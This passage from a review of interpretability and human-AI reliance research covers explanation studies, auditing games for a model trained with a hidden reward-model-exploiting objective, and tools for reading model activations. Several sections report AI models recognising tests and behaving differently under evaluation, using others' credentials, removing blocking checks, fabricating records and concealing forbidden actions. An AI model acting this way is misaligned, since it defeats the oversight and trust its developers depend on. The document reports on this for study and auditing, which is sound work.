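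Real explanations can move the two rates in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown explanations with examples had a higher switch rate than those shown only feature-based explanations (99% confidence interval, 0.3% to 32.9%). They also had a lower hold rate than those shown no explanation (95% confidence interval, 1.0% to 24.6%).

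Neither rate counts cases in which the person and the model both start out wrong and the person then finds the right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) places both rates within one of three main approaches to assessing reliance, and notes that little research has examined whether the approaches are valid across fields.

### A model much better than its users

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People are bad at this, but a simple linear model got 87% right. Each group had 80 workers, and each worker judged 20 reviews.

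| Information shown with the review | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Model's answer | 61.9% |
| Model's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Model's answer and a heatmap of important words | 72.5% |
| Model's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap seems to have helped a lot, but every group would have done better by copying the model, so anything that makes people agree with the model more often will raise their accuracy in this task. Lai and Tan therefore included a group whose heatmaps highlighted words at random. This group followed the model 73.4% of the time, which was more often than people who saw only its answer but less often than people with real heatmaps, who followed it 78.7% of the time (p < 0.001 for the difference between random and real heatmaps). People with real heatmaps did not follow correct answers significantly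 more often than incorrect ones.

Almost any extra detail seemed to make people trust the model more. Workers who heard that the model was only 50% accurate still trusted it more than people who heard nothing about its accuracy. This effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that the model was "correct 5 out of 10 times".

### A model about as good as its users

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. They selected examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone (84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions), so that people gained no advantage by copying its answers. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups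 also saw an explanation.

On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence but no explanation got 89% right, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. People who also saw the words behind the AI's answer got 88% right, not a significant difference (p = 0.24). Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in the other two tasks either.

On beer reviews and logic questions, people accepted the AI's answer more often when it was explained, whether or not it was correct. This tended to make them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews and learned to rely on it less.

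They also tried adaptive explanations, which supported only the AI's answer when it was confident and added the case for the alternative when it was unsure. People agreed with the unsure AI less often, as intended, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. Someone who doubts the AI still has to work out the right answer. Even explanations written by a human expert were no better for accuracy. But on beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the expert explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

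*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Adding written explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.52). The experiment therefore gives no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

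### What the explanations could add

In 2025, Guo and colleagues reanalysed the hotel-review study and the beer and book review tasks from Bansal and colleagues' study, using the values of explanation defined earlier. In the hotel-review study, heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13) compared with showing only the model's answer, and similar reviews raised it by 8. In the beer and book tasks, the effects of the explanations ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points compared with showing the model's confidence.

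Guo and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much people already knew. People judging hotel reviews without explanations used little of the available information, so they had a lot to gain. For beer and book reviews, an ideal agent who already knew people's unaided answers would have learned almost nothing more from most of the explanations. Guo and colleagues say researchers could have predicted the disappointing result before running the study, although their own calculation came after the results were known.

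This account does not fully explain the hotel-review gains. Random highlighting raised accuracy by 7 points (3 to 10), even though it contained no information about the review. Most of the 10-point gain from real heatmaps may therefore have come from people accepting the model's answer more often. The remaining 3 points are uncertain because the two intervals overlap. A placebo group is especially important when the model is much more accurate than its users, because without one, researchers can't distinguish a gain from persuasion from a gain from understanding.

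### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. (Guo and colleagues call this a meta-analysis of 370 studies, but many experiments contributed several effect sizes.) It measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread between results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations from the AI did not significantly change either comparison.

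The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. The combination beat both when people were better alone (g = 0.46), but adding a person worsened the AI's results when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. People scored 55% on fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 69%. On bird photos, people scored 81%, the AI also scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

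The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The team treats this result as exploratory because studies with explanations may differ in other ways, and the analysis did not correct for the number of factors tested. People could also gain over working alone by following a better AI more often, as in the hotel-review study.

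Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) interpret the 2024 data more hopefully in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, first released in December 2025. They found that only 10 of the 74 studies had any condition with feedback, meaning that participants were told the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, they did worse with AI than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both explanations and feedback, the human-AI combination tended to do better (g = 0.30, −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

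People plausibly need to see outcomes before they can learn which explanations accompany mistakes. But only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback, and the interval for those conditions includes zero. None of the studies compared groups with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback after every answer, and explanations still did no better than confidence, so feedback alone is not enough to make an explanation useful.

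### How closely people read explanations

An explanation cannot help someone who doesn't read it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study that analysed 283 people's predictions of whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and chose again. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the suggestion and its explanation. The researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation missed it. That explanation accompanied an easy case in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to read on. In general, participants spent about half as long on the explanation when the AI agreed with them.

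People switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right (the switch rate) and 34% of the time when it was wrong, so they kept their own answer in 66% of the cases where the AI was wrong (the hold rate). They could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by always copying the AI, which was right in 11 of 15 cases.

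The explanations did not clearly improve people's judgement of when to switch. People without experience of AI who read a written explanation switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). Spillner and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the figures for such subgroups rest on few people. Still, they resemble the worked example above, in which the explanation made officers follow the model equally often whether it was right or wrong.

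### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations rarely help because they describe how the AI reached its answer, when users need a way to check whether the answer is correct. They give the example of an AI that says whether a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. A person who hears only "yes" has to trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it in seconds and reject it if it runs through a wall. Tracing a valid route confirms that the answer is "yes", but finding a fault in the route does not prove that no other route exists.

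A list of feature scores doesn't let users check whether a prediction is correct. Someone who learns that a model gave heavy weight to an applicant's debts still doesn't know whether the applicant will repay. On this view, even a perfectly faithful explanation may be useless for deciding whether to follow a prediction, though it could help a developer find a bug.

To support the claim, Fok and Weld list results for 29 tasks from earlier studies, including the apartment-price experiments and the first study of fraud analysts. In their view, the explanations allowed verification in five of these tasks, and in all five, people working with AI did better than people or AI alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the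 results were published. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations before seeing any results.

Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can help without letting anyone verify the answer, because its usefulness depends on how it combines with the prediction and with what the person knows. For example, a fixed statement that a model is often wrong gives no information about a particular patient, but it could lead a doctor to give more weight to something noticed in the examination room. They argue that verifiability and usefulness coincide only to the extent that the explanation itself reveals the right answer.

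The objection refutes the claim that explanations are useful only if they allow verification. It weakens Fok and Weld's evidence less, because the people in Guo and colleagues' hotel-review study improved but never exceeded the model's own accuracy. It is still safer for designers to aim for answers that users can check quickly than for fuller accounts of the model's reasoning. When no quick check is possible, as in predicting whether an applicant will repay a loan, the best alternative may be to tell users when the model tends to fail.

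*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives a further reason to separate explanations from evidence. Participants who said they were more willing to rely on the AI tended to use its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. The correlations were small and do not show which causes which.

### Letting people ask questions

People might understand a model better if they could question it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people, who each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The AI was right 70% of the time. A control group saw only the advice. The other groups could also explore five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and counterfactuals. Depending on the group, they used a dashboard, a chat with preset questions, a chat that also prompted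 them to re-examine their own reasons, or a free conversation with an agent based on GPT-4.

| Interface | Switch rate | Hold rate | Accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Preset chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Preset chat with prompts to re-examine | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| Language model chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

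All four interfaces with explanations significantly lowered the hold rate, and only one of them, the preset chat, significantly raised the switch rate. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059), and every group would have done better by copying the AI's answers. Reporting only accuracy would have hidden how much more often people gave up correct answers when they saw explanations.

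The language model, the most fluent interface, had the worst results. People who talked to it spent almost three times as long on the study as the control group and kept their correct answers only 11% of the time. They were also significantly worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the features that mattered most to the AI. He and colleagues suspect that the conversation gave people an illusion of understanding. They added the language model group later and had not preregistered it. Each person could see at most three cases in which the AI was wrong, so each person's rate of keeping correct answers is a rough estimate, though the averages across about 60 people per group are more reliable. GPT-4 is an old model by 2026 standards. A newer one might explain the AI's reasons more accurately, but it might also be more persuasive.

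### Making people think first

Designers can try to stop people from accepting an AI's advice without thinking. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos that Spillner and colleagues summarise, compared three such "cognitive forcing" designs with ordinary explanations. One design required people to make their own decision before seeing the AI's. The forcing designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less. Spillner and colleagues also cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people working with AI performed better when they had to decide first.

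People who think first may become attached to their own answers. In the study by Spillner and colleagues, people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to switch afterwards. Asking people to think first could raise the hold rate and lower the switch rate by the same amount, replacing overreliance with underreliance. Researchers who report only a fall in overreliance would miss this.

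Thinking first also does not always prevent overreliance. All the participants in the loan experiment by He and colleagues gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, yet explanations still led many of them to abandon correct answers. The prompts to re-examine their reasons did not help significantly. But these prompts sent people back to the AI's explanations, and sending them back to the applicant's file instead might work better.

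### What participants are paid to do

Most of these experiments used online workers, whose pay can affect how carefully they consider advice. A worker on a flat fee can finish sooner by accepting every answer, which would look like overreliance caused by the explanation or the interface. Paying for each correct answer doesn't always solve this problem. Lai and Tan added a 40% bonus for each correct judgement, but the model was right 87% of the time, so people could earn the most by copying it.

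Bansal and colleagues designed their payments to avoid this. In the review tasks, people received $0.05 for each correct answer, plus a bonus of $0.50 for getting more than 90% right or $1.00 for more than 95%. Someone who copied the AI on all 50 reviews would get 42 right and earn $2.10, while someone who got 48 right would earn $3.40. This gave people a reason to look for the AI's mistakes, but it may also have made them more willing to override the AI than they would be in a job without such a threshold. In the logic task, people could still earn one of the bonuses by copying the AI.

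Researchers seldom examine how payment affects their results. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on decisions that online workers made with AI. Of the 97, 52 mentioned a bonus, but only 12 discussed how payment might have affected the results, and 8 did not mention payment. The few direct tests have had mixed results. One found that rewards affected overreliance, while another found that the amount at stake made no difference to people's trust in a model.

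A bonus can also reward the wrong decisions. Because a missed fraud costs the online retailer so much, paying its analysts the same for every correct answer would encourage them to approve orders they should decline. Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers decide which behaviour to encourage before they set the payments, and publish the scheme with their reasons.

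## Measuring interpretability for developers and auditors

Developers and auditors use explanations to find faults in a model, to change what it does, or to establish what it has learned. They know far more about machine learning than the online workers in most experiments, so it is easy to assume that they can tell a good explanation from a bad one. A 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, *Interpreting Interpretability*, gives reason to doubt this. The researchers took census data on people's incomes and planted faults of the sort that data scientists meet at work. In one case they gave some people the average age in place of their real one, as a programmer might when filling in missing values. (Chen and colleagues later used the same kind of fault to compare their trained algorithm with people.)

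Researchers observed eleven data scientists as they explored a dataset and a model trained on it, using either SHAP or a GAM with its curves. Another 197 answered a survey about charts from the same tools. Participants tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Some explained away suspicious patterns with a plausible story about the people in the data. Others trusted the tools partly because the software was publicly available.

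The study compared two tools only with each other, so it can't show whether data scientists would have found more of the faults with no tool. But it shows that knowing how models work is different from knowing how to read a particular explanation. A developer's approval of an explanation therefore needs checking as much as a loan officer's does.

### Checking a claim about a network's internals

A developer may not know whether an explanation of a large neural network is true. Someone who finds a pattern of activity in polite sentences might label it "politeness" when the network uses it for something else. Researchers usually test such a claim by changing the pattern and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a language model that sorts lists. If a researcher has correctly identified the part that compares two items, altering that part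 should make the model swap them.

The rest of the model's behaviour should stay the same. If a neuron controls only the tone of a review, altering it should not change the facts in the review, and the model should do as well as before on unrelated tests. The finding should also hold when someone rewords the input, retrains the model from a different random starting point, or moves to a larger model.

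Many findings about internal features have held up less well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams mapping the same model's features reported different results. A feature researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

These tests check the explanation but not its usefulness. To measure that, researchers have to give people or software a fault to find and see whether the explanation helps.

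### Finding a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an objective in a language model and asked four teams to discover it. They call this an auditing game.

The objective concerned reward models, which developers often use to train language models. A reward model scores answers by how much people would like them. Reward models make mistakes that a language model can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents that described such mistakes, for example a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of the mistakes, and it also exploited others that appeared only in the documents. This suggested that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models.

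The four teams knew nothing about the model's objective or training, and had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model and why. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find the objective.

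This is good evidence that an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but weaker evidence that interpretability tools helped. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, and the data included documents describing the reward models' supposed mistakes in plain English. A team could have found these with an ordinary text search. To find out how much sparse autoencoders add, researchers would need at least two teams with only the data, two with only the weights and two with both. Marks and colleagues compared eight techniques in a follow-up, but the people using them already knew what they were looking for.

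Researchers can now run such audits with AI agents in place of teams of people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made of two language models. The first describes in words a snapshot of the activity inside the model under study. The second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description alone. Training rewards them for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to preserve information about the activity.

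Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the tool to AI agents that investigated a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. These agents outperformed agents with other tools and could succeed without the model's training data. The planted fault was again a tendency to please reward models, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of recent papers. Without the training data, an agent can't simply find the documents that describe the fault, so this result is more direct evidence that seeing the model's internals helps. However, the researchers who made the tool also made the benchmark, and they tested how well the tool helps AI agents rather than people. A human auditor might be slower to notice a revealing phrase among thousands of descriptions, or quicker to see that a description makes no sense.

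The value of every auditing game as a test also depends on how closely the planted fault resembles a natural one. Marks and colleagues knew what fault their model had because they had trained it in. In a real audit, nobody knows in advance whether the model has a fault, so a team that finds nothing can't tell whether there was nothing to find or the search failed.

### How many features an auditor can use

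Guo and colleagues included a much simpler audit in the revised version of their paper. It measures how much of the available information the auditor uses, which the auditing games do not measure.

Guo and colleagues trained one small language model on toxic online comments and another on harmless ones. For each comment in a test set, they picked one of the two models at random and had it continue the text. The auditor saw the comment and the continuation, and had to decide whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. In five further conditions, the auditor also saw descriptions of the one to five internal features that a sparse autoencoder ranked as most important for that text.

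The auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy did not improve with one or two features, but rose by 2 percentage points with three features, 3 points with four and 4 points with five (95% interval for five features, 3 to 5 points).

An ideal agent would have gained nothing from the last two features. The information in the descriptions levelled off at three features, at about 96% of the possible gain. Guo and colleagues conclude that the auditor overlooked information it already had, and suggest training as a remedy. The extra features may also have helped by repeating the same information in different words, which can help a limited reader but not an ideal one. A designer who tested the auditor would show at least five features, rather than the three they would choose from the information alone.

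Only the prompts with features also told Qwen3-14B that it was a "model security analyst", so part of the gain over the condition without features could come from that role. The instructions were the same for one feature as for five, though, so they do not explain why accuracy rose with the number of features.

Qwen3-14B also wrote the descriptions of the features, so the experiment measures how well a small language model can use its own descriptions. A human auditor might find the same text more or less useful. The auditor also had to judge a model from one comment and one continuation, whereas real auditors can put thousands of questions to a model and follow up on anything odd.

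Auditors, however, need to answer different questions from people who use predictions. Guo and colleagues' proof that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal agent applies to questions about the case, such as whether a patient is ill, but not to an auditor's questions about the model. If two models can write the same harmless sentence, even someone who has read it perfectly may still learn from their internal activity which of them wrote it. Even an auditor without human limitations therefore has a reason to look inside a model.

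### Comparison with simpler methods

Developers and auditors usually have alternatives to interpretability, and these often take fewer resources. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives tax advice in 30 of 100 test conversations, and the bank wants it to stop. A developer finds an internal feature linked to tax and suppresses it, which cuts the number to 10. A colleague instead adds one sentence to the chatbot's instructions, which cuts it to 8. Orgad and colleagues call it "grading on a curve" when researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another, which leaves out alternatives like the colleague's sentence.

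AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, includes such rivals. One of its tests is steering, in which a method has to make a language model bring a given concept into its answers. Another language model judges whether the concept appears, whether the answer still follows the user's instruction, and whether it reads fluently. A method has to do reasonably well on all three to get a good score, so just making the model repeat the concept isn't enough.

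Prompting, which here means asking the model to include the concept, did best. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, came next. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. In a second test, detecting whether a concept was present in a text, the best methods did use the model's internal activity, but in a very simple way. One of them takes the average activity on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it.

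For steering, a developer could often do without a view of the internals. For detection, looking inside the network helped, but using the elaborate method to do so did not. Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result in 2025, when sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. A linear probe is a weighted sum like the apartment-price model, except that its inputs are the network's internal activity. Astral Codex Ten reports that attempts to use feature maps for practical jobs such as lie detection have mostly failed to beat simpler methods.

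Auditors also have an easier alternative to interpretability, which is to watch what the model does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three approaches: fixed tests for known problems, monitoring of models in training and real use, and AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. None of them requires looking at the model's internal activity. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records to replace lost ones. A new interpretability tool for auditors should find faults that these agents miss, or find the same faults sooner.

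Interpretability could help where behavioural tests fall short, because a model that recognises a test may act differently in it. OpenAI found that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The test scores were therefore inaccurate, though not in the direction one might fear. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production, so the tests remained useful for comparing models, but they were less reliable for estimating how often any one model would misbehave.

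### Judging interpretability by the actions it enables

Orgad and colleagues want interpretability research to routinely include comparisons like these. They propose judging the research by its actionability, and suggest two scales for it. Research is actionable if it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, towards a goal outside interpretability.

Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify the action. "This could inform safety research" is at the low end, and exact instructions with code are at the high end. Validation is how well researchers have shown that the action works. Several suggestions for making models cheaper to run are concrete but untested. Orgad and colleagues rank model editing high on both scales. In model editing, a developer changes selected weights so that a model gives a corrected answer, then checks that the correction worked and that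 nothing else changed.

They also ask researchers to name the people who would act. Their five audiences partly overlap with the stakeholder roles that Tomsett and colleagues described.

| Audience | Example of an action | What they need from the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers and researchers | Choose training data, or remove a behaviour | Analysis of individual training examples, or a method for changing behaviour |
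| Deployment engineers | Fix failures in one application | Reasons for the model's errors |
| Domain experts | Check the model's reasoning, or improve their own way of working | Explanations in terms of their own field |
| End users | Follow or override an output | A short reason in everyday terms, and controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce rules on compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

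The table groups auditors with policymakers and assigns summaries to both. Summaries would suit a regulator who checks compliance from documents, but the teams in the auditing game needed the weights and the training data. Anyone using the table still has to find out what work a particular auditor does.

Orgad and colleagues finish with a checklist for researchers:

1. Name the specific problem that the work should eventually help to solve.
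2. Identify who will use the results.
3. Say what decision or change the results make possible.
4. Carry out that change and measure its effect.
5. Use realistic conditions, including large models and real data.
6. Check that the method beats standard alternatives such as prompting, works in other settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact, and gives explanations its audience can use.

Few papers would pass this test. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues partly blame incentives, since conferences accept papers for a new method alone and may dismiss applications as mere engineering. Another obstacle is that most methods need a model's weights, which outsiders can't get for many of the most powerful models, even though concern about those models motivates much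 of the research.

The standard that Orgad and colleagues propose has a gap, because an action can succeed even when the explanation behind it is false. In the hotel-review study, one of the experiments on reliance, random highlighting improved people's accuracy. Similarly, a developer might remove a feature for the wrong reason and happen to improve the model. Orgad and colleagues include faithfulness among their criteria, and it needs to remain a separate test because a successful result does not show that the explanation was faithful.

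The standard is also harder to apply when the right action is to do nothing. An auditor who approves a model's release may never learn whether that decision was correct. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good way to verify that a model lacks a dangerous mechanism. Auditing games could help if some of the models had no planted fault, because researchers could then count false alarms as well as missed faults.

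### The pragmatic programme

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already adopted a similar position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible. They now pick problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, favour those where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and measure progress by results on a task. They try the simplest method first and use a more elaborate one only if it fails.

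Researchers have to choose tasks they can test on today's models, even though the worry is often about future models. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda discusses an influential example from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved well but often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's researchers found internal patterns associated with this suspicion and suppressed them, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. From this simple method, the developers learned that the original scores had overstated how well the model behaved, which they needed to know before release.

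Nanda and colleagues call their tasks proxy tasks, and Buçinca and colleagues showed with photos of meals that a proxy task can miss a difference that matters in the real one. A method that detects harmful requests in today's models may be no use for detecting a subtler kind of deception in later ones. But the programme gives researchers a quick way to learn that a method does not work, which the field had often lacked.

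### The case for curiosity

Eight days after the pragmatic programme appeared, the computer scientist David Bau published *In Defense of Curiosity*, a reply to this way of thinking. According to Orgad and colleagues, Bau argues that nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to useful actions, so researchers should follow their curiosity. Funding only work with an immediate use may prevent discoveries that later uses depend on.

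Orgad and colleagues reply that they want the field to keep track of what its findings make possible, which they think would increase its impact. They are not asking for all research to be useful immediately. Their own examples give Bau considerable support. A 2021 paper described part of a language model as a memory that looks up stored facts. It recommended no action, but it pointed later researchers towards model editing. Work on induction heads, circuits that copy patterns from earlier in a text, later influenced the design of Mamba, a rival to the most common type of language model. A reviewer who applied the checklist strictly would have failed both lines of work when they were new.

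The two sides disagree more about when to judge research than about what research to allow. A long delay between discovery and use makes it hard to tell research that needs more time from research that won't succeed. The work of Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, is a current example. In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. In October 2026, with newer AI tools and a different way of reading neurons, Cammarata estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning, as Hindustan Times reports in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. One image-recognition neuron had seemed to respond arbitrarily to foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata reinterpreted it as a detector of pointed objects.

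If this approach scales, people gave up on understanding individual neurons too soon. Nanda doubts that it would give a complete picture, because a neuron with a clear main meaning could still play a different role in combination with others. A fair test of the new neuron descriptions' usefulness would be to give them to auditing agents and see whether those agents find planted faults more often than agents without them. A poor result in 2026 would not rule out the descriptions being useful in 2030.

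### From mechanisms to text

Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. It used to seek a complete account of a network's mechanisms by breaking the network into understandable parts and describing how they work together. It now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account has proved difficult to produce, but turning a model's internal activity into text is proving practical.

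Lindsey gives several reasons. Developers have relied heavily on reading models' written reasoning, which may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. Investigators want to know why a model acted as it did, and they have to explain their findings to the public.

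The tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows how text can be useful. During Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it helped trace the model's unexpected answers in Russian to badly formatted training data. A developer can act on that finding by repairing the data. On Orgad and colleagues' scales, the finding is both concrete and easy to validate, since the Russian answers should stop once the data is repaired.

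The tool also suggested that the model recognised tests more often than its responses showed. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that, in a scenario that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, it refused and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activity read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Signs of such awareness appeared more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test.

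A rate just above 5% might be mostly false alarms, because the tool also reported awareness of a test in about 4% of ordinary conversations, where there was no test. Better evidence comes from the researchers' interventions. When they made the tests more realistic, or adjusted the model's internal representation of being in a test, the tool's readings moved in the expected direction. Researchers use the same kind of intervention to check claims about a single feature.

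Readable text may make errors harder to notice, since a fluent sentence could mix accurate and invented information. Training rewards the two language models for reconstructing activity but, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand. The researchers therefore confirmed their case studies with other methods. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

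### Whether the same output would help an ordinary user

Earlier tools would not help most people. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and similar tools "don't speak for themselves". A description in English removes that obstacle, but specialists get value from these descriptions partly by comparing many of them, knowing how often the tool raises a false alarm, and looking for confirmation elsewhere. A chatbot user who asks one question and reads one description can't do any of this.

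Suppose a tool detects every deceptive answer but also flags 4% of honest ones, and a chatbot deceives its users in 1 answer out of 1,000. In 100,000 answers, the tool would correctly flag 100 and wrongly flag about 4,000. An auditor would still find the tool useful, because software could sort through the roughly 4,100 warnings to find the 100 correct ones. But about 98% of the warnings shown to users would be wrong, so a sensible user would soon ignore them all.

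Users might also make the opposite mistake and read the description as a confession, or as proof that the model is sincere. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, chatting with a language model made people more likely to give up correct answers, and a fluent account of what a model is "thinking" could be as persuasive. Such an account would also usually be about something the user had not asked. Someone who asks whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol needs to know whether the chatbot's answer is right, and a model can be sincere about a false belief.

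Internal activity may still help users if someone turns it into a simpler signal. Researchers can use it to estimate the chance that an answer is wrong, and Orgad and colleagues suggest that such estimates could help people decide when to trust an output or let software pass hard cases to another system. The auditor's version and the user's version would then need separate tests. Researchers would count the planted faults that auditors find with and without the descriptions. To test the user's version, they would show one group the answer alone, a second group the answer with an estimate of its reliability, and a third group the answer with a description of the model's activity, then measure how often each group accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. A fourth group should see a placebo, such as a fluent description taken from an unrelated conversation.

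## Explaining decisions to the people they affect

An auditor can test a model on thousands of inputs, but a refused loan applicant usually gets one letter. The applicant may want to understand the refusal, contest it, or be approved next time, and an explanation needs to be tested separately for each of these purposes.

### Three accurate explanations of one refusal

Suppose a bank gives loan applicants one point for every $1,000 of yearly income. It subtracts two points for every $1,000 of debt and 15 points for each payment missed in the past five years. It approves anyone with 30 points or more. An applicant earns $42,000, owes $4,000 and has one missed payment on record from three years ago. The score is 42 − 8 − 15 = 19, so the bank refuses the loan.

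The bank could give any of these counterfactual explanations:

- Without the missed payment, you would have been approved (42 − 8 = 34).
- With an income of $53,000, you would have been approved (53 − 8 − 15 = 30).
- With no debt and an income of $45,000, you would have been approved (45 − 15 = 30).

All three explanations are accurate. If the bank tested them by changing the inputs and running the model again, each would score perfectly. But nobody can undo a missed payment, so the applicant cannot act on the explanation that mentions it. The bank could have turned the same fact into advice by adding that the payment will drop off the record in two years. A raise of $11,000 is possible but unlikely, while clearing the debt and earning $3,000 more may be within reach.

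If the record of the missed payment is wrong, the explanation that mentions it is the most useful of the three. It shows the applicant which entry to dispute, and correcting that entry would reverse the decision. An applicant who received only the advice about debt and income might follow it for a year without learning of the mistake.

### Testing each need

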